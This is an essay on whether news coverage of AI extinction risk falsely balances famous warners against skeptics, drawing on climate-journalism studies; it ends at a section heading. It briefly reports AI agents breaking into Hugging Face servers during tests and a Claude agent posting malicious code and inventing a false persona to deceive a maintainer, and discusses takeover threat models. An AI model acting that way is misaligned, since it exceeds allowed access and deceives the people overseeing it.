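# Famous AI Warners Against Famous Skeptics: Was the News Coverage Falsely Balanced?

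## What balance and false balance mean in journalism

In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" about artificial intelligence were being "pretty irresponsible". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited", and Fortune (2017) and other outlets presented the two remarks as a quarrel. Since 2014, news coverage of the dangers of advanced AI has often paired famous people who warn of catastrophe with famous people who dismiss the warning. Critics call this practice false balance, though they disagree about which side gained from it.

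Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer, describes two kinds of scenario. In one, an AI improves itself until it controls people, and in the other, a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to cause harm, for example by spreading a lethal disease. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, gave a similar warning less than a decade later. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of how likely these scenarios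 are. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

Warners are public figures who say this risk is serious enough to act on; skeptics are public figures who say it is negligible, remote or badly conceived. Geoffrey Hinton is a warner and Yann LeCun a skeptic, though they shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's argument that an AI system cares mainly about achieving whatever goal people give it, and may derive subgoals that lead it to want people gone. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all". He said that when OpenAI's agents broke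 into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were doing what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Both men start from much the same premise, that an agent pursues the goal it has, but Hinton thinks this pursuit is itself dangerous, while LeCun blames poorly designed environments, which he thinks competent engineers can fix. They also differ over whether public warnings do good. LeCun calls talk of AI killing everyone "incredibly destructive", which is close to what Zuckerberg was saying nine years earlier.

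### Why reporters quote two sides

In journalism, balance means presenting the main conflicting positions in a dispute and giving each roughly equal attention. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, take this definition from media scholar Robert Entman, who adds that legitimate spokespersons should represent each side. They also cite Herbert Gans, who observed that journalists find the sides by looking for the dominant, most widespread or most vocal positions. A small group can be very vocal, which causes much of the trouble with balance in science reporting.

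The first reason for the rule is fairness. In a political or social dispute, presenting each side's best case with equal weight helps prevent biased reporting. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, accepts this and objects only when reporters apply the rule to scientific questions, where competing views may have very unequal support.

Balance also protects the reporter. In the study *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Time (2025) acknowledges that reporters often lack the competence to judge what experts tell them. The media scholar Matt Carlson, on whom Time draws, argues that an attributed quote works as a form of evidence: the source makes the assertion and carries the burden of proof, while the journalist deflects criticism and avoids having to judge the claim. Deadlines also encourage reporters to rely on quotes.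 In Time's example, a reporter working alone on a Sunday calls a familiar source whose opinions on the matter are known. Quoting one such source from each camp gives the reporter a story that neither side can easily call slanted, without anyone in the newsroom having to decide who is right.

Conflict also makes a story more appealing. *Are Experts (News)Worthy?* (Merkley, 2020) describes news content as biased toward balance and conflict, with novelty and drama crowding out context. A quarrel between two well-known people offers a good deal of novelty and drama.

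### Four conditions

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, uses the term false balance for the reflex of balancing a story even when the weight of evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. That will do for climate change. It is too loose for a subject on which people dispute where the weight lies, so it helps to break the charge into parts. A news item is falsely balanced when:

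1. both sides answer the same question;
2. expert opinion on that question is lopsided;
3. the item gives the two sides parity, meaning roughly equal space, prominence and credibility;
4. the item does not tell the audience about the imbalance.

All four have to hold. An item that fails one of them may still be poor journalism, but its fault is something else.

Coverage can be falsely balanced only if both sides are addressing the same question, and Zuckerberg and Musk were not. Zuckerberg complained about the effect of spreading doomsday scenarios, without singling out Musk, and Musk's reply was about how much Zuckerberg knew. Neither remark addressed how likely AI is to cause extinction, so a tally of expert views on that likelihood could not show that the exchange misrepresented the experts. To call the coverage falsely balanced, a critic must also read the two men's wider positions into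 the quarrel. That may be reasonable, since readers probably do the same.

There is no agreed threshold for how lopsided expert opinion must be before equal coverage counts as false balance. Koehler puts agreement on human-caused warming at about 97% of climate experts, which is lopsided by any standard. A 60 to 40 split plainly is not, and anything in between is a matter of judgment. On climate, counting experts and weighing the evidence lead to the same conclusion. For an event that has not happened, the evidence is mostly argument and extrapolation, so the count of experts matters more. For AI, that count comes from surveys of AI researchers, and which side the majority is on matters as much as how large it is. Equal coverage overstates support for the skeptics if most of the relevant experts take the risk seriously, and for the warners if most dismiss it.

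Parity is hard to measure by time alone. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) coded for roughly equal attention and emphasis, without requiring equal time or space. Boykoff and Boykoff note that a new and complicated idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one, so equal time favors the side whose message is easier to understand. On AI it is not obvious which side that is, since "machines will take over" and "that's science fiction" are both quick to say.

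A single sentence can be enough to tell the audience where most experts stand. Weight-of-evidence reporting, which quotes both sides and includes this information, is not false balance as defined here, though Koehler applies the term even to paired comments that come with a full count of the experts. Statements of the consensus seem to be rare. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, Merkley examined nearly 300,000 US news articles and transcripts on ten science and economic issues with a clear consensus, and found that information about the consensus made up "an extremely small portion" of what a news consumer would see. Many of those items presumably quoted no dissenter, so the finding doesn't show how often stories that quoted both sides left out the consensus.

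### Climate change, the standard case

The study that gave the charge its numbers is the one by Boykoff and Boykoff. They searched for "global warming" in four US newspapers from 1988 to 2002: the *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *New York Times*. Leaving out opinion pieces, letters and book reviews, they had 3,543 news articles. They took every sixth one, which produced a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. Each of these went into one of four categories:

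| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case that humans contribute | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides, with emphasis on doubt | 6.18% |

The middle figure, 52.65%, is the famous one. A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* article is typical of this category. It reported that some scientists believe carbon dioxide is dangerously overheating the planet, but that skeptics contend there is no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. A reader would guess that scientists were evenly divided. Boykoff and Boykoff judged coverage closest to the science when reporters quoted both sides and emphasized the human contribution, so quoting a skeptic was not a fault in itself.

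The result is a little weaker because the authors measured coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, and treated the consensus as settled from the start. Coverage in 1988 and 1989 mostly stressed the human role. Balanced articles became the most common kind in 1990, and the authors count every year from then on as a significant departure from the science. But the geneticist Steve Jones, himself a critic of climate skeptics, wrote in 2011 that there had been a genuine scientific debate about the reality of climate change two decades earlier. If he is right, a balanced article was a much smaller error in 1990 than in 2002, because the science was less settled.

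The other weakness is in a second measure, for which Boykoff and Boykoff coded 367 articles on what to do about warming. They found that 78.20% gave balanced attention to courses of action from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory, and they counted this as bias too because they saw a scientific consensus for immediate and mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that the first measure had found a significant problem, but objected that the second confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection seems right. Climatologists have special authority on the causes of warming, but whether a government should make emission cuts compulsory also depends on costs and values, and other people have standing to disagree about that. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where the questions of whether it could cause extinction and whether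 development should slow down often appear in the same paragraph.

McAllister and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2019 with 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries and found much less false balance. Of the 2,662 articles that addressed the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) represented the science accurately and only 150 (under 6%) were falsely balanced. The samples are not strictly comparable, because the newer one covers more countries and includes letters and editorials, but the drop is so large that these differences probably do not explain it. McAllister and colleagues complain that other researchers still cite the 2004 figure as evidence of a current problem.

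### The BBC's review of its science coverage

The other standard reference is the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). The Trust, which governed the BBC, commissioned an assessment from Jones and a content analysis from Imperial College London for the review. Jones thought the science coverage was of high quality and improving. His main criticism was that the BBC applied its impartiality rules in an "over-rigid" way, which gave undue attention to marginal opinion on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, genetically modified crops and climate change. He caricatured the result as a dispute in which a mathematician finds that two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter sums up with something like 4.5.

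Jones's real cases are more instructive than the joke. In 2010 an inquiry cleared climate scientists at the University of East Anglia of dishonesty. *Newsnight*, the BBC's late-evening current affairs program, covered the news with a discussion in which a prominent climate change denier spoke first, last and longest, which is worse than giving both sides equal time. The same year, a radio item on genetically modified potatoes gave a Friends of the Earth campaigner more time than the researcher, who was not in the studio to answer a string of claims that Jones judged false.

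Jones had selected these cases, though, and the counts done at Imperial show a rather different pattern. Felicity Mellor, who led that work, told Gallagher (2011), in *BBC science coverage*, that most reports had nobody to provide a balancing viewpoint. Only a third of science news items included comments from more than one contributor besides the journalist, and only an eighth of broadcast items about new research included a scientist unconnected with it. When a second contributor appeared, they tended to challenge the values around the field. Television reports on genetically modified monkeys, for example, included anti-vivisectionists but no scientist who could discuss the limits of the work. That does not meet the conditions above for false balance, because the two sides were answering different questions. The charge of false balance fits some conspicuous BBC stories but not the BBC's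 science news in general, where the more common defect was a single unchallenged source.

Some BBC editors also rejected the principle. Ceri Thomas, who edited the radio program *Today*, told Jones that if orthodoxy is right, it should be able to defeat its critics. John Bridcut, who wrote an earlier BBC report on impartiality, thought the difficulty was knowing when a debate is over, and wanted dissenters heard, even if not with equal time. Jones himself supplied a good example for their side. News organizations failed to report the Australian scientists who said that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, an idea that seemed eccentric until it won a Nobel Prize. Still, by accepting that dissenters need not get equal time, Bridcut conceded most of what Jones was asking for. The BBC Trust endorsed Jones's recommendations and said that avoiding false balance did not mean excluding critical opinion.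 *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'* (Ponsford, 2014) reports that, three years later, Jones complained that the corporation was making the same mistakes.

### Faults that resemble false balance

A false dichotomy presents two positions as the only ones when there are others, regardless of how many experts hold each. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, then turned to people who were "less pessimistic" and quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a conversation program called Cleverbot, who believed that humans would stay in charge for a fairly long time. Further down, Carpenter said that nobody can know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us. He expected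 a good outcome but allowed for a terrible one, a third position that a reader who stopped at the contrast with Hawking would have missed.

Sensationalism is exaggeration for effect, and a one-sided story can be as sensational as a balanced one. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* described the 2017 exchange as a "spat over killer AI" in which Zuckerberg parked "driverless tanks" on Musk's lawn, although Zuckerberg's own example had been safer cars. The headline would have been just as exaggerated whether AI researchers all agreed with one of the two men or were evenly divided.

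Reliance on celebrity sources means choosing people to quote for their fame when the subject calls for some other qualification. Hawking was a great theoretical physicist, and his warning about AI came in reply to a question about the new version of the software he used to speak. If the BBC had quoted only Hawking, its report could not have been falsely balanced, but there would have been the same doubt about his standing on AI. A celebrity can still be right, and one who repeats what most specialists think gives the audience a fair idea of expert opinion.

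## The main pairings, from Hawking and Musk to Hinton and LeCun

Some pairings start when one well-known person attacks another and reporters cover the quarrel. Others start when a reporter writing about a single warning looks for someone who disagrees. A reporter who picks the opponent bears more of the blame if two unequal sides end up looking equal, though anyone covering a quarrel can still report what other experts think. After Hawking's warning in December 2014, reporters put together the contrast themselves.

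### Hawking and the people who answered him

The BBC presented Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, as disagreeing with Hawking, but none of the Carpenter quotes it published refer to Hawking. The BBC drew the contrast in its own words, writing "others are less gloomy" near the top of the article and "others are less pessimistic" just before Carpenter's first quote. Carpenter was the only one of these "others" it quoted.

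Counting quoted words is an easy but crude test of parity. On the danger of AI, Hawking has 43 words and Musk, quoted further down, has 4 ("our biggest existential threat"), for a total of 47. Carpenter, the skeptic, has 66, but he spent 36 of them conceding that AI might destroy us, and only the other 30 are reassuring. The two sides got roughly equal space, but Hawking was more prominent because he had the headline and the first quote and was far more famous.

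Hawking and Carpenter barely disagreed. Carpenter thought researchers were a long way from building full AI but still expected it within a few decades. He predicted a good outcome, but a person can do that and still think a bad one quite possible. The BBC didn't report what the rest of the field expected.

Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency, went to specialists. Four days after the BBC's report, Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, told AFP's readers that experts were "divided" and gave the views of seven people:

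| Who | Field | View |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Cerqui | Anthropology, Lausanne | Agreed with Hawking; "we are heading down the road he talked about" |
| Nick Bostrom | Impacts of future technology, Oxford | No immediate threat, but "significant existential risks" later |
| Stuart Armstrong | Researcher, Oxford | Predictions of AI within 15 to 25 years have kept failing |
| Jean-Gabriel Ganascia | AI and moral philosophy, Paris | Warning "over the top", with no data behind it |
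| Mathieu Lafourcade | AI and language, Montpellier | "A little apocalyptic"; beating people at chess is not greater intelligence |
| Allan Tucker | Computer science, Brunel | Nothing yet close to true AI; a drive to survive is hard to build in |
| Tony Cohn | Automated reasoning, Leeds | Full AI still many decades away; robots lack common sense |

Two of the seven took the threat seriously and five urged caution about it, including all four who worked in AI or computer science. A careful reader could work this out from the job descriptions, but "divided" suggests a more even split.

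The tally also mixes two questions, how dangerous AI would be and how soon it might arrive. Only Ganascia and Lafourcade called the warning itself exaggerated. Armstrong, Cohn and, for the most part, Tucker were talking about how far off AI was, and Bostrom agreed that the threat was not immediate. Armstrong's line came from his book *Smarter than Us*, which suggests he took the idea seriously. AFP still did a better job than the BBC. Its reporters found people who had studied the matter and told readers outright that these people disagreed. But the views of seven people in one week of December 2014 are very weak evidence about a whole field.

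### Musk against Zuckerberg, and then Pinker

Musk and Zuckerberg had been arguing for years before the broadcast of July 2017. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a *New York Times* article, traced the argument to a dinner on November 19, 2014, two weeks before the BBC published Hawking's warning. Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to his home in Palo Alto. Zuckerberg, two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI lab and two other executives tried to talk Musk out of his fears. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk said, according to LeCun, who ran the lab and was there. LeCun was therefore on the skeptics' side more than eight years before he became the usual opponent in news reports. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned him to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

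The principals began this quarrel, but other people helped make it public. Earlier in July 2017, Musk had told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Zuckerberg then complained about doomsday talk in his Sunday broadcast without naming Musk. Somebody tweeted a business journal's article, saying that Zuckerberg had blasted Musk's warnings, and Musk replied to that tweet with his line about Zuckerberg's limited understanding. Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, told the story for Fortune as the latest punch in an ongoing fight, opening with "Popcorn, please." She had few arguments to report. Zuckerberg had listed ways AI would improve people's lives. When a Twitter user asked Musk for strong arguments in writing, he answered that a movie on the subject was coming soon. Samuelson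 did not mention what AI researchers thought.

In Fortune's next story, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) wrote that many other AI experts shared Zuckerberg's beliefs. As evidence he quoted Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, who had told Wired that many in the field had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers. Vanian also included Musk's argument that an AI told only to maximize the value of a hedge fund's portfolio might bet against consumer stocks, buy defense stocks and start a war. This is fairly close to weight-of-evidence reporting, because it gives the warner's reasoning and states where experts stood. But the statement about experts rests on one professor, and "many" could mean anything from a vocal minority to nearly everyone.

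In 2018, Metz reported a stronger claim from Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of starting to worry about superintelligence (AI that can outthink people in general) was "very much a fringe argument". If Etzioni was right, any report that gave Musk equal standing with his critics was falsely balanced in Musk's favor.

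Metz also reported facts that weaken Etzioni's claim. At a private conference in January 2017, a moderator asked nine panelists whether superintelligence was possible. All said yes except Musk, who answered "No" as a joke. Many researchers, including the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the self-learning methods behind the Go program AlphaGo were a path to superintelligence. Both laboratories had set up AI safety groups. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said of the systems his field was building that "we cannot understand their impact". This evidence makes "fringe" look too strong, but it doesn't refute Etzioni, because people can think superintelligence is possible and still see no reason to worry yet. Metz printed no count that could settle the question.

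The same article describes a pairing staged as live entertainment. In March 2018, at an invitation-only conference that Amazon and its chief executive Jeff Bezos organized in Palm Springs, the roboticist Rodney Brooks debated the dangers of AI with Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster. Harris argued that an arms race toward AI might leave researchers no time to make it safe. Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up," and implied that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. After the moderator stopped them and invited questions, Etzioni, also a skeptic, took the microphone. With Brooks urging him on, he went up on stage and criticized Harris for three minutes.

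Metz gave the last word to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. Hassabis thought that the threat had not arrived and that researchers should use the time they had to prepare for it. But the headline presented the debate as a feud between two men, which gave anyone who read no further a false dichotomy.

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said on a Wired podcast in February 2018 that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker described as the first kind of advanced AI people would see. He added that Musk did not seem to worry that his cars would decide to mow people down. Musk replied on Twitter on February 27 that even Pinker apparently didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's software, and general AI, which would have vastly more computing power and an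 open-ended goal.

Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*, reported this for Fortune and sided with Musk. He called Pinker's remark "deeply silly", explained the distinction between narrow and general AI at some length, and reminded readers that Pinker was a psychologist and linguist with no background in technology. Morris left out what AI researchers thought, but he clearly did not treat the two sides as equal. As with Zuckerberg, Musk and Pinker were talking past each other. Pinker had questioned whether Musk's conduct matched his warnings, and Musk answered that Pinker had confused two kinds of AI. I think most readers would agree that Musk had the better of that exchange, but it didn't show how likely a catastrophe was.

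### AI scientists take over the warning in 2023

Until 2023, a skeptic could answer a warning by asking what the warner knew about AI, as Etzioni did. That became much harder when Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI themselves.

*Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a draft collection of quotations from the research group AI Impacts, records a change in Bengio's view between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 he told the writer Martin Ford that he was not concerned about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. He said their scenarios were "not realistic" and did not fit the way researchers were building AI, though he thought it fine for some people to study the question. A reporter could have quoted him as a skeptic that year. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of very large AI systems. AI Impacts expects strong selection bias in the quotations,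 but that bias is unlikely to explain Bengio's reversal.

In May 2023 Bengio also told the *Financial Times* that if experts disagree, then nobody knows whether AI could be dangerous, and if nobody knows, people must act to protect themselves. A skeptic may take the same disagreement as grounds for staying calm. By Bengio's reasoning, a story that only quotes one expert from each camp gives the public a reason for precaution, even if the camps are very unequal in size.

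Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported Hinton's account of his change of view, given in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton said that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. By May 2023 he was telling the US broadcaster NPR that there was "a serious danger" of machines smarter than us arriving fairly soon and taking control. In February 2024 he told the *Financial Times* there was a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. That figure is alarming, but it also means Hinton thought humanity was much more likely to survive those two decades. A report leaves this out if it simply presents him as a man who fears extinction and sets him against one who doesn't.

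LeCun did not change his view. He told Ford in 2018 that the desire to take over the world is tied to testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. In a 2019 Facebook discussion with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said he expected mistakes like those made with early jetliners and cars, but denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. He called the March 2023 letter "a new wave of obscurantism" and said governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He had won the same prize as Hinton and Bengio but held the opposite view, so he was the obvious person for a reporter to call. In June 2023 he argued against Bengio at the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto.

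The extinction statement of May 2023 showed how the group of prominent people warning about AI had changed. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Hassabis, who five years earlier had thought Musk's views extreme. The statement is a single 22-word sentence. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023), the organizers kept it short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. A signature therefore showed only that someone thought the risk deserved priority, not how likely they thought extinction was or what they wanted anyone to do.

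Some reporters covering the statement found a different kind of opponent. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine best known for its Doomsday Clock, quoted a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. She accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from what their companies were already doing, such as taking data, wasting energy and amplifying bias. Bender and the signatories were largely addressing different questions, since a person could accept her account of the companies' motives and still think the risk real. John Mecklin, the magazine's editor, more or less did so when he told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they got governments to act. CJR itself wrote that "many experts" saw warnings about extinction as misplaced or premature. Vanian had written six years earlier that many experts agreed with Zuckerberg,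 and neither article said how many.

### The "hoax" remark of September 2026

Critics and reviewers continued to oppose later warnings. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, reviewed it for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Marcus had told Ford in 2018 that AI was unlikely to escape control any time soon, but he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He found the book useful as a call to take AI risk seriously but unconvincing on how AI would kill everyone.

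A much larger wave of coverage began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on social media that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Some outlets did not look for another side. The headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) advertised nine experts warning that AI could kill us all very soon.

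Marcus, a skeptic, objected to this kind of coverage. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) called Coxon the "media darling of the moment" after a television interview, though he also defended Coxon against what he saw as lies about his career. He complained that journalists rarely separated two kinds of claims Coxon had made. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could testify to what colleagues there believed, but that did not make him an authority on how a machine would exterminate the human species. The distinction seems right to me, and it applies equally to the many reports that quote a company's chief executive on extinction.

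Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, in *Scientific American*, set Coxon and Hubinger against security experts who argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. These critics disagreed with the warners about extinction, but would have had little in common with the next person to join the debate.

That person was US President Donald Trump. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk backed him. On Monday, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" in a series of social media posts, attacked Amodei in particular, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.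 The people involved started the quarrel themselves, and it would have been news without reporters' help.

Reporters still had to choose whom else to quote. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), set Amodei, Altman and Musk against Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also called the risks overblown. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, added David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and explained the remark mainly as politics. Basu quoted no scientist on either side. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump with Europe and China, which were both calling for guardrails. The usual scientific skeptics were easy to find that autumn, but these reports featured a president and his allies in business and government instead.

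AFP's report is the most instructive because the agency had handled Hawking's warning so differently in 2014. RTL Today ran it in full as *Truth Social posts* (2026). Besides the company chiefs, AFP cited the United Nations human rights chief, who spoke of "unprecedented risks", and China's minister of state security, who was concerned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order in China. That concern has little to do with machines wiping out humanity. Near the end AFP wrote that "others urged a broader perspective", much as the BBC had introduced Carpenter twelve years earlier. The person AFP cited for this perspective was a 56-year-old consultant from Memphis, who hoped AI would turn out to be "another obstacle or blessing". AFP's 2014 story included seven researchers, but this one included no independent AI scientist.

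Trump had compared the fear of AI to what he called the global warming scam. AFP noted that he dismissed climate change "in the face of scientific evidence", but wrote nothing comparable about AI. The difference is defensible because a reporter can rely on a well-documented consensus about climate, while a similar sentence about AI would take some research and somebody would dispute it. Readers still had to infer expert opinion on AI from a list of executives and officials. That list was lopsided against Trump, so the report did not present the two sides as equal, even though he had the headline and most of the vivid quotes.

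Hinton joined the quarrel in October. IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (2026) both put his insults in the headline. Musk's remark about Zuckerberg had made headlines in the same way in 2017. In both cases, an insult about the other man's knowledge fit in a headline more easily than an argument about AI.

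### LeCun and Jordan in October 2026

LeCun has left Meta (formerly Facebook), where he was chief AI scientist, and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, describes it as a Paris company building world models for industry. A world model is an AI system that learns how its surroundings behave so it can predict what will happen next.

LeCun has changed employers but largely kept his views. In the interview with Forlini in which he said he had no fear of extinction, he called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He blamed the mood inside AI companies on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has paid much attention to the risks of AI, and called it "super toxic". Forlini noted that Amodei has denied being an adherent. She also told readers that LeCun was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who was not deeply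 concerned about AI. Samuelson and Morris had not given this kind of context. It was useful, but a two-to-one split among prizewinners doesn't show what the thousands of other researchers think.

LeCun began this exchange by attacking Amodei by name, and other outlets then turned it into a debate. The introduction to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, on the French site Developpez.com, described the exchange as a head-on clash between two radically different visions of the industry, LeCun's engineering optimism and Amodei's alarmist caution, and mentioned no third position.

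LeCun gave the fullest version of his present argument at a press event in Seoul on October 12, which 박 (2026) covered for the Korean site iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI taking over the world was science fiction because today's systems are not intelligent enough to control people. Outside mathematics and software, he argued, they mostly reproduce knowledge that humans have already accumulated. He expected AI to advance gradually and in many areas at once, so that no superhuman system would suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also thought that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. The reporter contrasted this with calls from Amodei and Altman to slow down. Those calls rest partly on the speed of AI progress and on AI helping to build the next generation of AI, so LeCun's claim about gradual progress is the part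 of his argument that responds to them directly. His exception for mathematics and software complicates that claim, since these are the skills an AI would need most to help build its successors.

The French newspaper *Libération* published an assembled pairing a week earlier. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) interviewed Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who had spent years objecting to the term "artificial intelligence", and asked him why Hinton and Bengio were amplifying the warnings. Jordan was mild about Bengio, who at least worked directly on safety, but harsh about Hinton. As Jordan tells it, Hinton believes that researchers understand the brain well enough to reproduce it in silicon, that they can copy the result as often as they like, and that the copies will pool what they learn and improve exponentially. Jordan found none of these steps credible. Hinton was not there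 to confirm or dispute this account of his reasoning.

Jordan also said he saw the fear among young people at AI companies, many of them from philosophy and the humanities, and not among researchers. Etzioni had said nearly the same in 2018, when it was easier to believe. In 2026 Cerf gave Jordan two Turing Award winners as counterexamples. Two exceptions cannot show what most researchers think, but Jordan offered no figures for his claim either.

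He was more forgiving toward journalists. He thought they bore some responsibility for the alarm, but that it was hard for any of them not to write the story when all the others were writing it. Cerf said the alarm had become the dominant discourse within a few weeks. If that is right, a skeptic's interview in *Libération* added a view that French readers had not been hearing much, which is a fair reason to give one side a whole page.

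### The Hinton Lectures of November 2026

The AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity, held the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9 to 11. Its stated purpose is to increase awareness and understanding of the catastrophic risks of AI (AI Safety Foundation, *Watch live*, 2026). Hinton hosted, and the lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano's current posts include a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and an advisory role at the US government's center for AI standards (Scott, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

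Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible, but hoped governments would slow development and make the actual odds lower.

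The journalist Paul Wells quoted these passages at length in his newsletter. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) has a subheading saying that AI "will probably kill most of us", which it attributes to a top researcher. The words Wells quotes from the first lecture are frightening, but weaker than that. Christiano gave even odds of a takeover if nobody slowed development, thought it reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened, and said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability below 50%.

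Field quoted only Hinton and Christiano in her report for Forbes Australia. She repeated Christiano's story of a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a software site during a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent then created a false persona to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. Field included no comment from Anthropic or the institute, and quoted no researcher who thought three years was too short. She did write that many people assume the threat is decades away, but not whether those people included experts.

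A lecture has no opposing speaker, so reporters in Toronto who wanted one would have had to find one, as the BBC did with Carpenter. Field presented only one side, so her choice cannot be false balance. It has the fault that Mellor's team found most often in the BBC's science news, which is that nobody in the report was in a position to question the source.

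## How common the pairing was in news coverage

People remember the best-known pairings because they were prominent, so those examples cannot show how often reporters paired a famous warner with a famous skeptic. The claim that such pairings were a regular part of AI coverage could mean that they made up a good share of all AI news, or a good share of the much smaller body of news about existential risk. Content analyses are strong evidence against the first claim but barely test the second.

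### Existential risk as a share of AI news

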